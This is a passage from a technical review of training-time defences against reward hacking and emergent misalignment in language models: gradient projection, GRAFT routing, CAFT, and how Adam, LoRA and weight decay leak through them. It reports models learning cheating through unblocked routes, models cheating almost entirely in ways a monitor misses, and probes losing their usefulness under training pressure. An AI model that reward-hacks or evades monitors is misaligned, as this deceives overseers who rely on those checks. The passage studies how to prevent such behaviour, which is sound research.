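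Results in *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) suggest how much stale directions matter. The paper compares OGD, which stores each task's output gradients once, with OGD+, a variant that also keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients after each new task. A small network learned 15 digit-recognition tasks in turn, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. Afterwards, accuracy on the first task was 42% with OGD and 70% with OGD+. On 15 tasks with scrambled pixels, it was 39% with OGD and 75% with OGD+. Some of this advantage may come from blocking more directions, because OGD+ adds the new gradients to the stored ones.

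Recomputing a direction usually takes another pass through the network, which about doubled the compute needed for training even with SafeGrad's less compute-intensive loss. Blocking several behaviors would require a gradient for each. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning*, report less than 2% extra training time for a method that refreshes its subspace every ten steps, but that method builds the subspace from gradients saved during training. To prevent a behavior, a developer would need fresh gradients on examples of that behavior. The extra compute may be worthwhile when the direction appears only during training, as in Reddy and colleagues' Mistral model.

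### How Adam undoes a projection

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam keeps running averages of a weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (s). It corrects both for having started at zero, then changes the weight by −ηm/(√s + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, the corrected averages are the gradient g and its square g², so Adam divides g by roughly its own absolute value. This is why the projected gradient (0.4, −0.2) in the earlier example became (1, −1).

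The dot product of (1, −1) with the blocked direction (1, 2) is −1 instead of 0, so the weights move 0.45η along the blocked direction. Without projection, Adam would have moved them 1.34η the opposite way. If the gradient stays the same, every later step adds the same drift. The block holds under Adam if it covers a single weight, because projection then makes that weight's gradient exactly zero and both of Adam's running averages stay at zero.

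This problem went unnoticed at first because OWM, OGD and GPM used plain gradient descent in their original experiments. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that an agent learning three games in turn forgot the earlier ones when GPM passed its projected gradients to Adam. The paper's solution, Adam-GP, projects Adam's output instead.

Some methods remove only part of the gradient in the blocked subspace, and Adam can cancel the reduction completely. If a method halves a weight's gradient, both m and √s halve, and Adam takes the same step as before. Hu and colleagues calculate that removing a share α of the gradient raises the effective learning rate along the protected direction by a factor of 1/(1 − α). The formula is exact only for a direction that lies along a single weight, but it was close to their experimental results. With α at 0.5, it predicts a factor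 of 2, and they measured 2.14. With α at 0.8, it predicts 5, and they measured 5.38.

Their repair puts the projected gradient in m and the original gradient in s, so that halving the gradient halves the step. They tested it on a language model with 256 million weights that learned eight kinds of text in turn. Forgetting (lower is better) was 12.6 with ordinary Adam, 11.0 with the projected gradient in both averages, and 9.1 with the repair. When they kept the projected gradient in m but shrank s by the predicted amount, forgetting rose back to 10.8. This is good evidence that the denominator caused most of the difference.

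The repair doesn't make the update exactly orthogonal to the blocked direction, though. If the original gradient is (3, 1), projecting out (1, 2) leaves (2, −1). Dividing by the sizes of the original entries gives (0.67, −1), which still has a component along (1, 2).

The repair alone also failed when the new text overlapped heavily with the old. Forgetting was 13.2 with ordinary Adam and 14.1 with the repair alone. It fell to 9.4 only when Hu and colleagues also weakened the projection as more of the gradient fell inside the protected subspace. Weakening the projection this way makes sense for protecting skills, because new text that resembles the old text can refresh what the model already knows. It would be a poor rule for preventing a behavior, because a large gradient inside the blocked subspace would mean that the data were training the behavior strongly, and the rule would respond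 by weakening the block.

### Projecting the final update

When a developer starts or changes a block during training, momentum (the running average m) can keep moving the weights in the newly blocked direction. Hu and colleagues prove that projecting the gradient is equivalent to projecting m only if the old momentum has no component in the blocked subspace. Suppose β₁ is 0.9 and the gradient has been steady. With plain momentum, the weights continue along the blocked direction by 0.9 of an ordinary step, then 0.81, then 0.73 and so on, adding up to nine ordinary steps. The problem recurs if the developer recomputes the direction often, because m still contains gradients that were acceptable under the previous direction.

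Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also moves the weights along a blocked direction regardless of the gradient. This hardly matters in a short run. Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps with settings that would shrink the weights by at most about 0.3%, but over 20,000 steps at the same rate, the weights could shrink by more than a quarter.

The developer can avoid all these leaks by computing the complete update, including momentum, Adam's rescaling and weight decay, and projecting it just before changing the weights. The weights then stay fixed along v, apart from rounding errors, which the developer can confirm by measuring the total movement along v during training. Measuring movement outside the trusted directions would also help explain why Deng and colleagues' models began to hack later in training at the higher ranks. Any such movement would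 suggest a leak, but if there were none, curvature could still be the cause.

Projecting Adam's output can make the loss rise. Suppose the gradient is (1, 3) and the blocked direction is (1, 2). Adam's first step uses (1, 1), and projecting out the blocked direction leaves (0.4, −0.2). Moving against this vector raises the loss by about 0.2η, where η is the learning rate. Projecting the original gradient would have given (−0.4, 0.2), which points the opposite way.

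To avoid this, the projection has to take Adam's rescaling into account. Let D be the diagonal matrix that multiplies each gradient entry by Adam's scaling factor. The update

u = Dg − [(v·Dg)/(v·Dv)] Dv

is at right angles to v and, if we leave momentum aside, never raises the loss to first order. In the example, D has the entries 1 and 1/3, and u is about (−0.29, 0.14), which lowers the loss while respecting the block.

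### Natural-gradient and orthogonalizing optimizers

Natural-gradient descent rescales the gradient with F⁻¹ instead of D. F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much small weight changes alter the model's output probabilities. Yadav and colleagues combined natural-gradient descent with OGD in a method called ONG. It multiplies the new gradient by F⁻¹, then projects out stored gradients that it has also multiplied by F⁻¹.

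The combination performed much worse than OGD. Average forgetting rose from 4 to 59 points on the scrambled digits and from 16 to 29 on the rotated ones. Yadav and colleagues suggest that natural gradients need a different kind of projection, and a first-order calculation supports this. To keep an old output fixed, a step must be orthogonal to that output's gradient ∇f, but ONG makes it orthogonal to F⁻¹∇f. If ∇f is (1, 2) and F⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 1 and 1/4, ONG stores (1, 0.5). The step (0.5, −1) is orthogonal to this stored vector, but its dot product with ∇f is −1.5, so it changes the old output.

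In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) build the Fisher matrix into the projection. Their optimizer, FOPNG, beat OGD on four of five image benchmarks and did poorly only on scrambled digits. It took 40–80% more time than OGD or EWC. But its published formula isn't an exact projection. In a model with one weight, blocking that weight should leave no update, but the formula leaves 1 − F times the gradient, where F is the new task's Fisher value, and then rescales the step to a fixed length. The results support using Fisher information, but they don't show how well an exact block would work.

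Muon, which works on whole weight matrices, keeps the singular directions of the momentum matrix but sets every nonzero singular value to one. This can break a projection in the same way Adam does. For example, Muon turns a two-by-two diagonal matrix with entries 0.4 and −0.2 into one with entries 1 and −1. But it doesn't break GPM's kind of block, which removes whole input directions from a layer, because the rows of Muon's update span the same space as the rows of the momentum matrix. An input direction that is absent from the momentum is therefore absent from the update, and the same is true of output directions.

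FOGO builds on Muon and corrects the update after orthogonalizing it, which is the safer order. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the correction doesn't increase the update's weighted size along remembered directions. The proof covers only the compressed vectors, before FOGO converts the correction back to full size, and it doesn't cover weight decay, which FOGO applies separately. The protection is inexact but seems to help. On the sequence of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, forgetting without replay was 9.4 points with Muon and 6.8 with FOGO.

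### Blocking a direction in one layer's output

For a single linear layer y = Wx, projecting v out of the output gradient a gives a stronger guarantee. With a′ = a − (a·v)v in place of a, the layer's output along v for any input x′ after a plain gradient step is

v·(W − ηa′xᵀ)x′ = v·Wx′ − η(v·a′)(x·x′) = v·Wx′

because v·a′ is zero. This holds for steps of any size, for any number of steps and for inputs that never appeared in training. Adam breaks the guarantee unless v corresponds to a single output unit, because it rescales each entry of a′xᵀ separately.

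The guarantee covers the layer's weights, but changes in earlier layers can still alter the layer's input, and so its output along v. Suppose the output along v is x₁ + 2x₂. The projection keeps the coefficients 1 and 2 fixed, but if earlier layers change the input from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the output along v rises from 1 to 3.

Training can cause such a change even when the gradient has no component along v. Suppose the layer has a second output equal to x₂, and raising it lowers the loss. The projection leaves the gradient for that output intact, so the earlier layers learn to raise x₂, and the output along v rises twice as fast. Grant and colleagues derived the same interaction for a whole network. Projecting v out at every layer doesn't prevent it, because each layer's input can still change. Nadaf's method avoids it during training by removing the subspace from the activations themselves,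 which keeps that component at zero however the weights change.

### LoRA's two factors

LoRA makes projection in weight space more complicated because it trains a product, BA. If a step changes the factors by δB and δA, the product changes by

δB A + B δA + δB δA

Projecting the gradient on the full matrix W doesn't guarantee that the change in the product of B and A avoids the blocked direction. Suppose a layer has two weights, B has reached (1, 1) and A is 1. The developer now blocks (1, 2), and the projected gradient on W is (0.4, −0.2). The step subtracts η(0.4, −0.2) from B and 0.2η from A. To first order, the product changes by −η(0.6, 0), which has a component along (1, 2).

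Blocking an output direction v from the start avoids this under plain gradient descent. B starts at zero, so if every update to B is at right angles to v, the output of BA has no component along v, whatever A learns. Input directions are harder to block because A starts with random values, from which the developer also has to remove the blocked direction.

A developer could instead project the gradients on A and B, using the behavior's gradient on the same two factors. But while B is zero, changing A has no effect on the model, so the behavior's gradient on A is also zero. A direction stored at that point doesn't block any change to A, and it is out of date as soon as B starts to grow. LoRA doesn't avoid the problem with Adam either. In a LoRA experiment on Llama-2-7B, Hu and colleagues found that putting the projected gradient in both of Adam's averages raised the effective learning rate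 along protected directions by a factor of 1.62.

### How GRAFT corrects for Adam

Routing avoids many of these problems because it blocks individual weights instead of directions that combine them. The list of weights stays the same throughout training, so it can't become outdated. If a weight's gradient is always zero, Adam doesn't change that weight, except through any weight decay.

GRAFT is more complicated because its retain adapter learns from unflagged replies but not from flagged ones. In a simple example that ignores the anchor replies and uses one weight from each adapter, unflagged replies contribute 1 to each weight's gradient and flagged replies contribute 3. Without routing, both gradients would be 4. With routing, the retain gradient is 1 and the forget gradient is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7. If these values stay constant, ordinary Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights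 take a step of size η, just as they would without routing.

Ward and colleagues therefore put the routed gradient in m and the unrouted gradient in s, much as Hu and colleagues do for projection. The steps become η/4 for the retain weight and 7η/4 for the forget weight. They add up to 2η, the same total as without routing, so the model as a whole still learns detected cheating at about the normal rate.

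The main experiments don't compare GRAFT with and without this correction, so it's unclear how much the correction matters in practice. Even with ordinary Adam, flagged replies couldn't update the retain adapter. But Adam would enlarge that adapter's steps on unflagged replies, which include any cheating the monitor missed.

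## Whether the model learns the behavior another way

A block can stop the model from changing along the blocked direction and still fail to prevent the behavior, because the model can learn it through other directions. Each training step lowers the loss along the directions that remain open, and if some of those also produce the behavior, training strengthens it. This can happen without the model detecting the block or intending to evade it.

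### Why one blocked route may not be enough

Suppose the training data reward a behavior that a model can produce through two internal routes, with strengths p and q. The model has fully learned the behavior when 3p + q = 1, and the loss is

½(1 − 3p − q)²

Both strengths start at zero. The gradient on p is always three times the gradient on q, so ordinary training ends with p = 0.3 and q = 0.1. The stronger route then supplies 90% of the behavior and the weaker one 10%. If the developer blocks p, training raises q to 1 and the model still learns the whole behavior, but takes ten times as long.

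A block on the strongest route can therefore look successful in a short experiment. How long the block works depends on the routes that remain. If a behavior had 100 equally strong routes and ten were blocked, learning it would take only 11% longer. Goodfire's prediction that projection will eventually fail could be correct in either case, but if the blocked route was much stronger than the rest, a developer might finish training before the failure appeared.

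A model may also need only a very small update to learn a behavior. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes TinyLoRA, a version of LoRA that can train as few as one number, and reports strong results on mathematics tests with extremely small updates. With fewer than a million trainable numbers, reinforcement learning worked much better than supervised fine-tuning. If a model can learn to cheat with updates as small as those for mathematical reasoning, blocking ten directions out of billions leaves many others in which it could do so. Confining training to a few trusted directions may not prevent cheating either, and Deng and colleagues' models did eventually hack at the higher ranks.

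Gradient projection works better when the model can fit the data without the unwanted behavior. Suppose a model can learn to give bad car advice through a malicious persona with strength p, a narrow habit with strength n, or a weaker version of the persona with strength q, and it fits the data when 3p + 2n + q = 1. In ordinary training, the two persona routes supply 71% of that total. If the developer blocks p, the narrow habit supplies 80% and the remaining persona route supplies 20%. Training stops strengthening the persona once the model fits the data.

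*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, by a co-author of the paper on concept ablation fine-tuning, argues that an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way to do well on the task. If the model could also do well by learning the generalization the developer wants, the intervention only has to be harder to get around than that generalization is to learn. By this reasoning, projection has a better chance against emergent misalignment than against reward hacking, where the cheating itself earns the reward.

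### Misalignment returning through other features

*BLOCK-EM* kept training a model with a block in place until misalignment returned, then examined how it had returned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice. They had already found 20 sparse autoencoder features in layer 20 that could both cause and repair misalignment, and they penalized the model whenever one of these features moved past its original value in the harmful direction. After one epoch, 40% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned without the penalty, compared with 2.8% with the strongest penalty. Over further epochs, misalignment gradually returned even with a strong penalty.

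The researchers considered three explanations. The features might have changed their meaning, the layers after layer 20 might have learned to recreate the behavior, or training might have used other directions in layer 20 or earlier. Their tests favor the last of these:

- The sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the layer's activations well throughout training. This makes a change of meaning less likely but doesn't rule it out.
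- Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20, so changes in those layers weren't necessary.
- Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's as the model wrote each token eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present at that layer.
- A new search found other layer-20 features that could steer the model toward misalignment. Penalizing both sets of features kept misalignment lower during long training.

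This is good evidence that training can lead a model to use substitute directions, even when the data don't strictly require the broad trait. However, a penalty discourages movement instead of forbidding it, as a projection does. It also changes the loss, so some of the pressure to use other features may come from the penalty itself.

A result from Nadaf also suggests that a model can produce a trait in several ways. Projecting the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training prevented misalignment entirely, but projecting it out of an already misaligned model's activations while it wrote its answers removed only 36% of the misalignment. The rest may have come through other directions, although projecting after training could also be a weaker intervention.

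### Removing the trait from the activation gradient

Grant and colleagues ran the most direct test of projection against a trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one epoch on the evil responses from their comparison of defenses, and changed the activation gradient at every token in all 28 layers. Let g be the negative activation gradient at a token, so that g points in the direction that lowers the loss. Let v be that layer's "evil" persona vector, scaled to length one, and let s = g·v. A positive s means that training pushes toward the trait. They compared three changes:

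- Removing the component replaces g with g − sv.
- Forcing it against the trait replaces g with g − sv − |s|v.
- Forcing it toward the trait replaces g with g − sv + |s|v.

The first change is ordinary projection. The table gives the evil score after training. The defenses are preventative steering at ε = 2 and inoculation with three prompts, which are the matched settings from that comparison.

| Defense | Direction changed | Gradient unchanged | Component removed | Forced against | Forced toward |
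|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Evil | 90.0 | 89.6 | 0.5 | 96.1 |
| None | Random | 90.0 | 90.2 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Steering | Evil | 23.6 | 43.2 | 0.4 | 91.5 |
| Steering | Random | 23.6 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 27.8 |
| Inoculation | Evil | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 90.7 |
| Inoculation | Random | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 2.0 |

Removing the component had no detectable effect on an undefended model, perhaps partly because the component was so small. At layer 20, the average cosine similarity between g and the persona vector was only about 0.012 before training. The projection therefore left nearly all of the gradient intact, which was apparently enough to teach the trait.

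Activations can still move along v after this kind of projection, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the model became evil through other directions, through v itself, or both. Measuring how far the activations moved along v in this run would help distinguish these explanations. For comparison, ordinary training on the same data moved them 5.7 units toward the trait.

### Why pushing against the trait worked briefly

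Forcing the component against the trait almost eliminated the trait, but this is a much stronger intervention than a block. Suppose s is 3, −2, 1 and −1 at four tokens. These values add up to 1, a small push toward the trait. Removing the component reduces the total to 0. Forcing every value to be negative makes the total −7, a push against the trait seven times as large as the original push.

The random-direction controls show that the effect depends on the persona vector, not just on changing the gradient. Forcing the gradient's component along that vector toward the trait gave a model trained only on normal responses an evil score of 97.7, compared with 0.0 without the change. So the direction influences the trait, even though removing it from the gradient doesn't prevent the trait.

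The push also damaged the model. Within one epoch, the coherence score, which measures whether answers are well-formed and relevant, was 89.4 with ordinary training, 81.8 when the researchers forced the component against the trait and 31.0 when they forced it toward the trait. When they continued to force it against the trait for three epochs, coherence fell to zero, and the training loss dropped to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61.

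Grant and colleagues traced the collapse to activations moving further and further along the persona vector. The average component at layer 20 went from −22.8 to −859.8. With normal preventative steering, it settled at −30.2, because the opposing push faded as the model adapted to the steering vector. Forcing the sign prevented this adjustment because every token kept pushing the activations the same way, however far they had already moved. Preventative steering at strengths of 100 or more also destroyed coherence. These longer runs and the extreme steering runs used an earlier version of the persona vector.

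The results under the two defenses are more evidence for multiple routes. Removing the component weakened preventative steering, raising the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, but more than half of the protection remained. Removing it made no difference to inoculation, so the inoculation prompts protected the model without relying on the gradient along this direction. Undefended training also taught the trait without relying on that part of the gradient.

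### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues reported much better results with a related method, CAFT, in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). CAFT removes chosen directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, as in Nadaf's successful experiment, but not afterwards. The aim is for the model to learn its task without using the concepts those directions represent. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) summarizes the main results. In models trained to write insecure code, CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B.

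CAFT removes the directions from both the activations and the gradient. The researchers behind it later tested each effect separately on the same two models:

| Version | Activations along the chosen directions | Gradient along the chosen directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full CAFT | Removed | Removed |
| Activations only | Removed | Unchanged |
| Gradient only | Unchanged | Removed |

In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment, while changing only the gradient gave most of the benefit of full CAFT. The researchers could not explain why the models differed.

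The activations-only version has an obvious weakness. If more of the trait would lower the loss, gradient updates push the earlier layers to produce more of it, but the method removes the trait before the later layers can use it. The loss doesn't fall, so the updates keep increasing the trait in the earlier layers. When the developer stops removing the directions after training, all of the accumulated trait reaches the later layers. This could explain why the method failed in one model, though it doesn't explain why it succeeded in the other.

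The gradient-only version is the same kind of projection that Grant and colleagues tested, so its success is direct evidence against the claim that removing a concept from the gradient can never work.

### Whether removing a direction amounts to steering

One objection is that CAFT may protect models in the same way as preventative steering, by pushing activations toward the trait during training. CAFT sets the activation's component along the trait direction to zero, and if that component is normally negative, this moves the activation toward the trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, proposed this explanation for CAFT's success against evil and sycophancy.

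Grant and colleagues found that, before training, the average component of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's layer-20 activations along the "evil" persona vector was −22.9. Setting this component to zero, as CAFT does, would move the activations 22.9 units toward the trait, four times as far as training on evil data without a defense moved them. CAFT could therefore act as strong preventative steering in such a model.

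The effect could also go the other way. If the normal component is positive, setting it to zero steers the model away from the trait, and training may compensate by strengthening the trait. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Nadaf reports that steering away from a persona during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, while steering with a random vector of the same length lowered it. The experiment had only one training run per condition.

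Steering may explain why changing only the activations worked in one of the CAFT models. It can't explain why changing only the gradient worked in the other, because that version adds nothing to the activations. A researcher could test the steering explanation without any training by removing the directions from the original model and checking whether its answers become more or less misaligned. Another test would be to set the component along each direction to its usual average instead of zero, which would still keep the direction from carrying information about the input but wouldn't shift the average activation toward or away from the trait.

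The same question applies to Nadaf's successful projection. Its random control removed the same number of directions, but probably not the same amount of activation. A fairer control would also match the amount of activation removed.

### Why the gradient tests may disagree

The two studies chose their directions differently. Grant and colleagues used one persona vector in each layer, computed from prompted responses before fine-tuning. These vectors represent the concept of evil but may miss most of the changes fine-tuning makes when it teaches evil behavior. The CAFT researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Because these directions came from changes that training had made, blocking them probably removed more of the relevant gradient. But to find directions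 this way, a developer must first let a copy of the model learn the bad behavior.

The studies also differed in their training data. The evil responses directly taught the model to be evil, so it couldn't fit them without learning something like the trait. The CAFT models learned to write insecure code, which a model can do without becoming generally malicious. In the simplified example, the model can fit the insecure code through the narrow route n, so the projection only has to steer training toward that route rather than the persona.

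Nadaf's failed weight-gradient projection gives some support to the explanation based on directions. It also targeted emergent misalignment, but took its directions from prompts. Misalignment still reached 11.5% when training kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. Weight changes inside the subspace were therefore enough to produce some misalignment, but the model could become as misaligned as usual without them. The experiment isn't a close match to either study, because it projected weight gradients instead of activation gradients and trained only two types of weight matrix. Nadaf's successful activation projection trained seven, so the two Nadaf experiments differed in more than where the projection acted.

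An experiment that varied the directions and the data separately could reconcile the results. Researchers could train one model on evil responses and, in a separate run, on insecure code. For each dataset, they could project out either directions from persona prompts or the same number of directions from a trial fine-tuning run. As a control, they could remove random directions that carry an equal share of the gradient. If the source of the directions matters most, the trial-run directions should work on both datasets. If the data matter most, the trial-run directions should eventually fail on the evil responses, and the prompt directions might work on insecure code.

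The length of training would matter too, because in the two-route example a projection that works for one epoch may fail after ten. The researchers would need to keep training well past the point at which an unprotected model learns the trait, then measure the activations along the blocked directions. If misalignment returned while those activations stayed the same, the model would have learned it through another route.

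### Whether this makes models harder to interpret

Choosing which parts of a gradient to keep requires tools for reading the model's internal features. Developers may want to use the same tools to check whether the finished model is deceptive. Critics worry that using them in training will make them useless for that check. Some call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique".

The standard example involves a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations. If the developer adds the probe's score to the loss, training has two ways to reduce it. The model can stop having deceptive thoughts, or it can represent them in a form that the probe doesn't recognize. With d as the probe's score and λ as the strength of the penalty, the new loss is

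L + λd

Any change that lowers d now reduces the loss, whether or not the behavior changes.

Defenders of gradient selection reply that it adds no such term to the loss. The developer uses the tool to decide which parts of an update to apply, so nothing rewards the model for fooling the tool. In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, an online discussion, one participant calls this a structural difference from the standard case but doubts that it settles the matter. Another answers that it would help only if the developer could correctly interpret every component of the gradient, because otherwise the optimization pressure moves into the components nobody understands.

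The two-route example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose a tool detects the behavior only through p, a projection holds p at zero, and training raises q until the behavior is fully present. The tool then reports that the behavior is absent, even though nothing rewarded the model for hiding from it. The lack of an incentive to hide therefore doesn't guarantee that the tool will keep working.

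Ward and colleagues found the same kind of selection in an experiment. In their six toy environments, they left out of training the replies that a monitor flagged as cheating. This didn't penalize detected cheating, but only undetected cheating could be reinforced. The models continued to cheat, almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. Gradient projection filters parts of a gradient rather than whole replies, but both methods remove what the tool detects and leave the rest of the training signal in place.

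However, a model can still be interpretable after one detector stops working. When misalignment returned in the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, the original search method found new features that could produce it. The features chosen earlier no longer covered the behavior, but the sparse autoencoder and the search still worked. A fair test would measure how well newly trained probes detect the behavior in a model trained with a block and in an ordinary model that misbehaves equally often.

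Goodfire also used a probe to reward a model for reducing hallucinations. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training couldn't lower the probe's score by changing its own representations. Goodfire reports that the method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. This is evidence that using a probe in training doesn't always make it unreliable, although Goodfire used the probe for rewards and not for projection.

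Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing as a safeguard. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, because they run continually. A final test can use tools that need more compute, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire acknowledges that the tools could fail together if they rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts.

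*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that researchers should settle such questions by experiment. All training optimizes some imperfect measure of good behavior, and it isn't yet clear that interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final test. But the author is more worried about methods that regularly retrain the tool, for example every 100 steps. A model might respond to each new probe by changing its representations again, until no simple probe works. This is a problem for projection, because recomputing the blocked direction is the main way to keep it accurate as the model changes.

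Some commenters on the post object that developers need at least one detector that training has never influenced. They also expect AI companies to adopt any technique that seems to solve reward hacking unless someone has already shown that it hides the behavior. One commenter thinks this is the wrong burden of proof and wants evidence that a detector still works before anyone relies on the technique.

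### Why routing creates less pressure to evade a monitor

Routing leaves the easiest path to a behavior open but puts it in weights that the developer will delete. If p in the two-route example is in the removable weights and q is in the ordinary weights, training ends with 90% of the behavior in the removable weights, so deleting them leaves 10%. If the developer instead blocked p and trained for long enough, the model would learn the whole behavior through q.

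This suggests a way to combine projection with routing. A developer could send the part of each update that lies in a known persona subspace to a removable adapter, and apply the rest to the ordinary weights. The model could still learn through the subspace during training, so learning the behavior through other routes would reduce the loss by less. The method would still depend on finding the right subspace. If the adapter held only the weaker route q, deleting the adapter would leave 90% of the behavior.

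GRAFT uses a monitor's flags instead of a known subspace. The toy environment with questions about household objects shows why this puts less pressure on the monitor than a reward penalty does. A correct answer earns 1.0, and each rewarded emphatic word adds 0.1. The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". The table shows the rewards under each method, with an example penalty of 0.5.

| Reply | Reward penalty | Filtering | GRAFT |
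|---|---|---|---|
| "A banana is yellow." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "A banana is actually yellow." | 0.6 | Left out of training | 1.1 |
| "A banana is indeed yellow." | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a penalty or a filter, the only form of cheating that earns reward is "indeed", which the monitor misses. With GRAFT, both forms earn the same reward, so the model gains nothing by switching to "indeed". Ward and colleagues found that before deletion, the GRAFT models did not learn to avoid the forms of cheating that the monitor could detect.

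The weights that remain after deletion are less well protected, because replies with "indeed" also update them, much as they would with filtering. The deployed model therefore learns some cheating unless undetected cheating stays rare or most of the learning from it happens in the removable weights.

Anchor training, which trains the retained weights alone, can create another leak. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own anchor examples. If it earns reward by cheating undetected in the anchor environment, it will cheat more often there, and the retained weights will receive still more examples of cheating. Penalizing flagged replies during anchor training, as in the toy environments, also brings back some of the pressure to evade the monitor. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this feedback loop because its examples are fixed, so Ward and colleagues consider a small amount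 of cheating in its anchor data acceptable. Selective Gradient Masking has the same advantage because it also trains on fixed text.

A developer could also reintroduce the pressure by using the monitor to choose among finished models. Even if no training run rewards evasion, picking the model with the fewest flags favors one whose cheating the monitor can't detect.

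## What each method costs in wanted skills

A developer could prevent every unwanted behavior by not training the model, so a low rate of cheating or misalignment means little unless the model also learned what the developer wanted. Interference is the share of this useful learning that a defense removes because that learning overlaps with the unwanted learning.

### How overlap turns into lost learning

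For projection, interference depends on an angle. Let u be the gradient for a wanted skill, scaled to length one, let v be the blocked direction, and let θ be the angle between them. The dot product u·v is then cos θ, and projection leaves

u′ = u − (cos θ)v

The squared length of u′ is 1 − cos²θ, or sin²θ. With learning rate η, a small step against u lowers the loss on the skill by η, while a step against u′ lowers it by η(u·u′) = η sin²θ. Interference is therefore cos²θ.

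| Angle between useful and blocked directions | Improvement kept | Interference | Improvement kept if the step is restored to full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 45° | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 20° | 12% | 88% | 34% |

The last column is sin θ. Projection shortens the gradient, and a developer can recover some of the lost progress by raising the learning rate until the step is as long as before. Sun and colleagues proved that no permitted step of that length lowers the loss faster, at least to first order. But a higher learning rate also speeds up any unwanted learning that the projection fails to block.

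Developers may block extra directions in case the unwanted behavior uses them, but each one that overlaps with the useful gradient removes some of the improvement in the wanted skill. If the blocked directions are at right angles to one another, the total fraction removed is the sum of the squared cosines of their angles to the useful gradient. Blocking one direction 80 degrees from that gradient removes only 3% of the improvement, but blocking ten such directions removes 30%.

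The formula also ignores sign. It gives the same loss of skill for an angle of 160 degrees as for one of 20, even though at 160 degrees learning the skill would move the model away from the unwanted behavior. A one-sided rule like GEM's avoids this loss by projecting only when a step would strengthen the behavior.

Interference measures how much a block slows learning, which can differ from how much skill the model has lost by the end of training. If the gradients stayed the same, a model that kept 12% of its improvement per step would need about 8.5 times as many steps to improve by the same amount. When a skill can be learned in several ways, longer training can make up the difference, unless all of those ways lie inside the blocked subspace. Longer training can let an unwanted behavior return in the same way.

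SafeGrad lost about half a point of accuracy, mostly on labeling movie reviews, which suggests that projection can interfere only slightly with wanted skills. But the model has little to learn in that task. A harder test would use data from which the model learns both a wanted skill and an unwanted behavior.

### The selective generalization benchmark

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues built two such tests and compared seven methods on them in *Selective Generalization* (2025). Each method could use only a small set of examples of good behavior, less than a quarter the size of the training data. These examples didn't cover every situation in which the unwanted behavior appeared, because a real developer couldn't anticipate them all.

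In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which they treated as the wanted skill. It stood in for behavior that is useful in one setting and dangerous elsewhere. A good method would let the model learn to give this advice without becoming misaligned on other subjects. The alignment data were about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

In the other test, Gemma-2b-it, a model with about two billion weights, learned to find greatest common divisors. Some training examples were problems to solve, and others gave a proposed answer for the model to confirm. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model never had to disagree. It got better at these problems and at finding remainders, a related operation that wasn't in the data. But it became sycophantic, confirming false claims even when it gave the right answer to a direct question. The alignment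 data showed an assistant correcting false claims about capital cities.

The seven methods were:

- mixing the alignment data into the training data, sometimes with extra weight;
- a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on the alignment data;
- a penalty for changing its internal representations of those data;
- projecting the training gradient at right angles to the alignment gradient;
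- Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes onto a subspace taken from the difference between a raw model and its aligned version;
- DPO on pairs of good and bad replies;
- O-LoRA, with separate adapters for the task and the alignment data.

In the medical test, the KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Plain mixing slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. Giving the alignment data more weight improved alignment, but the model learned less of the medical behavior. Safe LoRA did worst of the plotted methods, and O-LoRA performed so poorly that the researchers left it off the plots. Results varied little between runs. Another group had also found a KL penalty better than mixing on the same medical data.

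In the sycophancy test, gradient projection had the best combination of mathematical skill and resistance to false claims. The KL penalty and the penalty on representations also looked promising. The projection result is the most direct evidence that the method can separate a wanted lesson from an unwanted one, but it is weak. Even with six training runs per method, the 95% confidence intervals were wide, partly because sycophancy varied greatly between runs on the same training data.

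The comparison also gave projection only one setting, while several other methods had a strength that the researchers could vary. They saw no obvious way to vary projection. A commenter on the post by Azarbal and colleagues suggested TorchJD, a software library that can adjust the balance between the two gradients. A simpler option is to remove only a share β of the blocked component:

g′ = g − β(g·v)v

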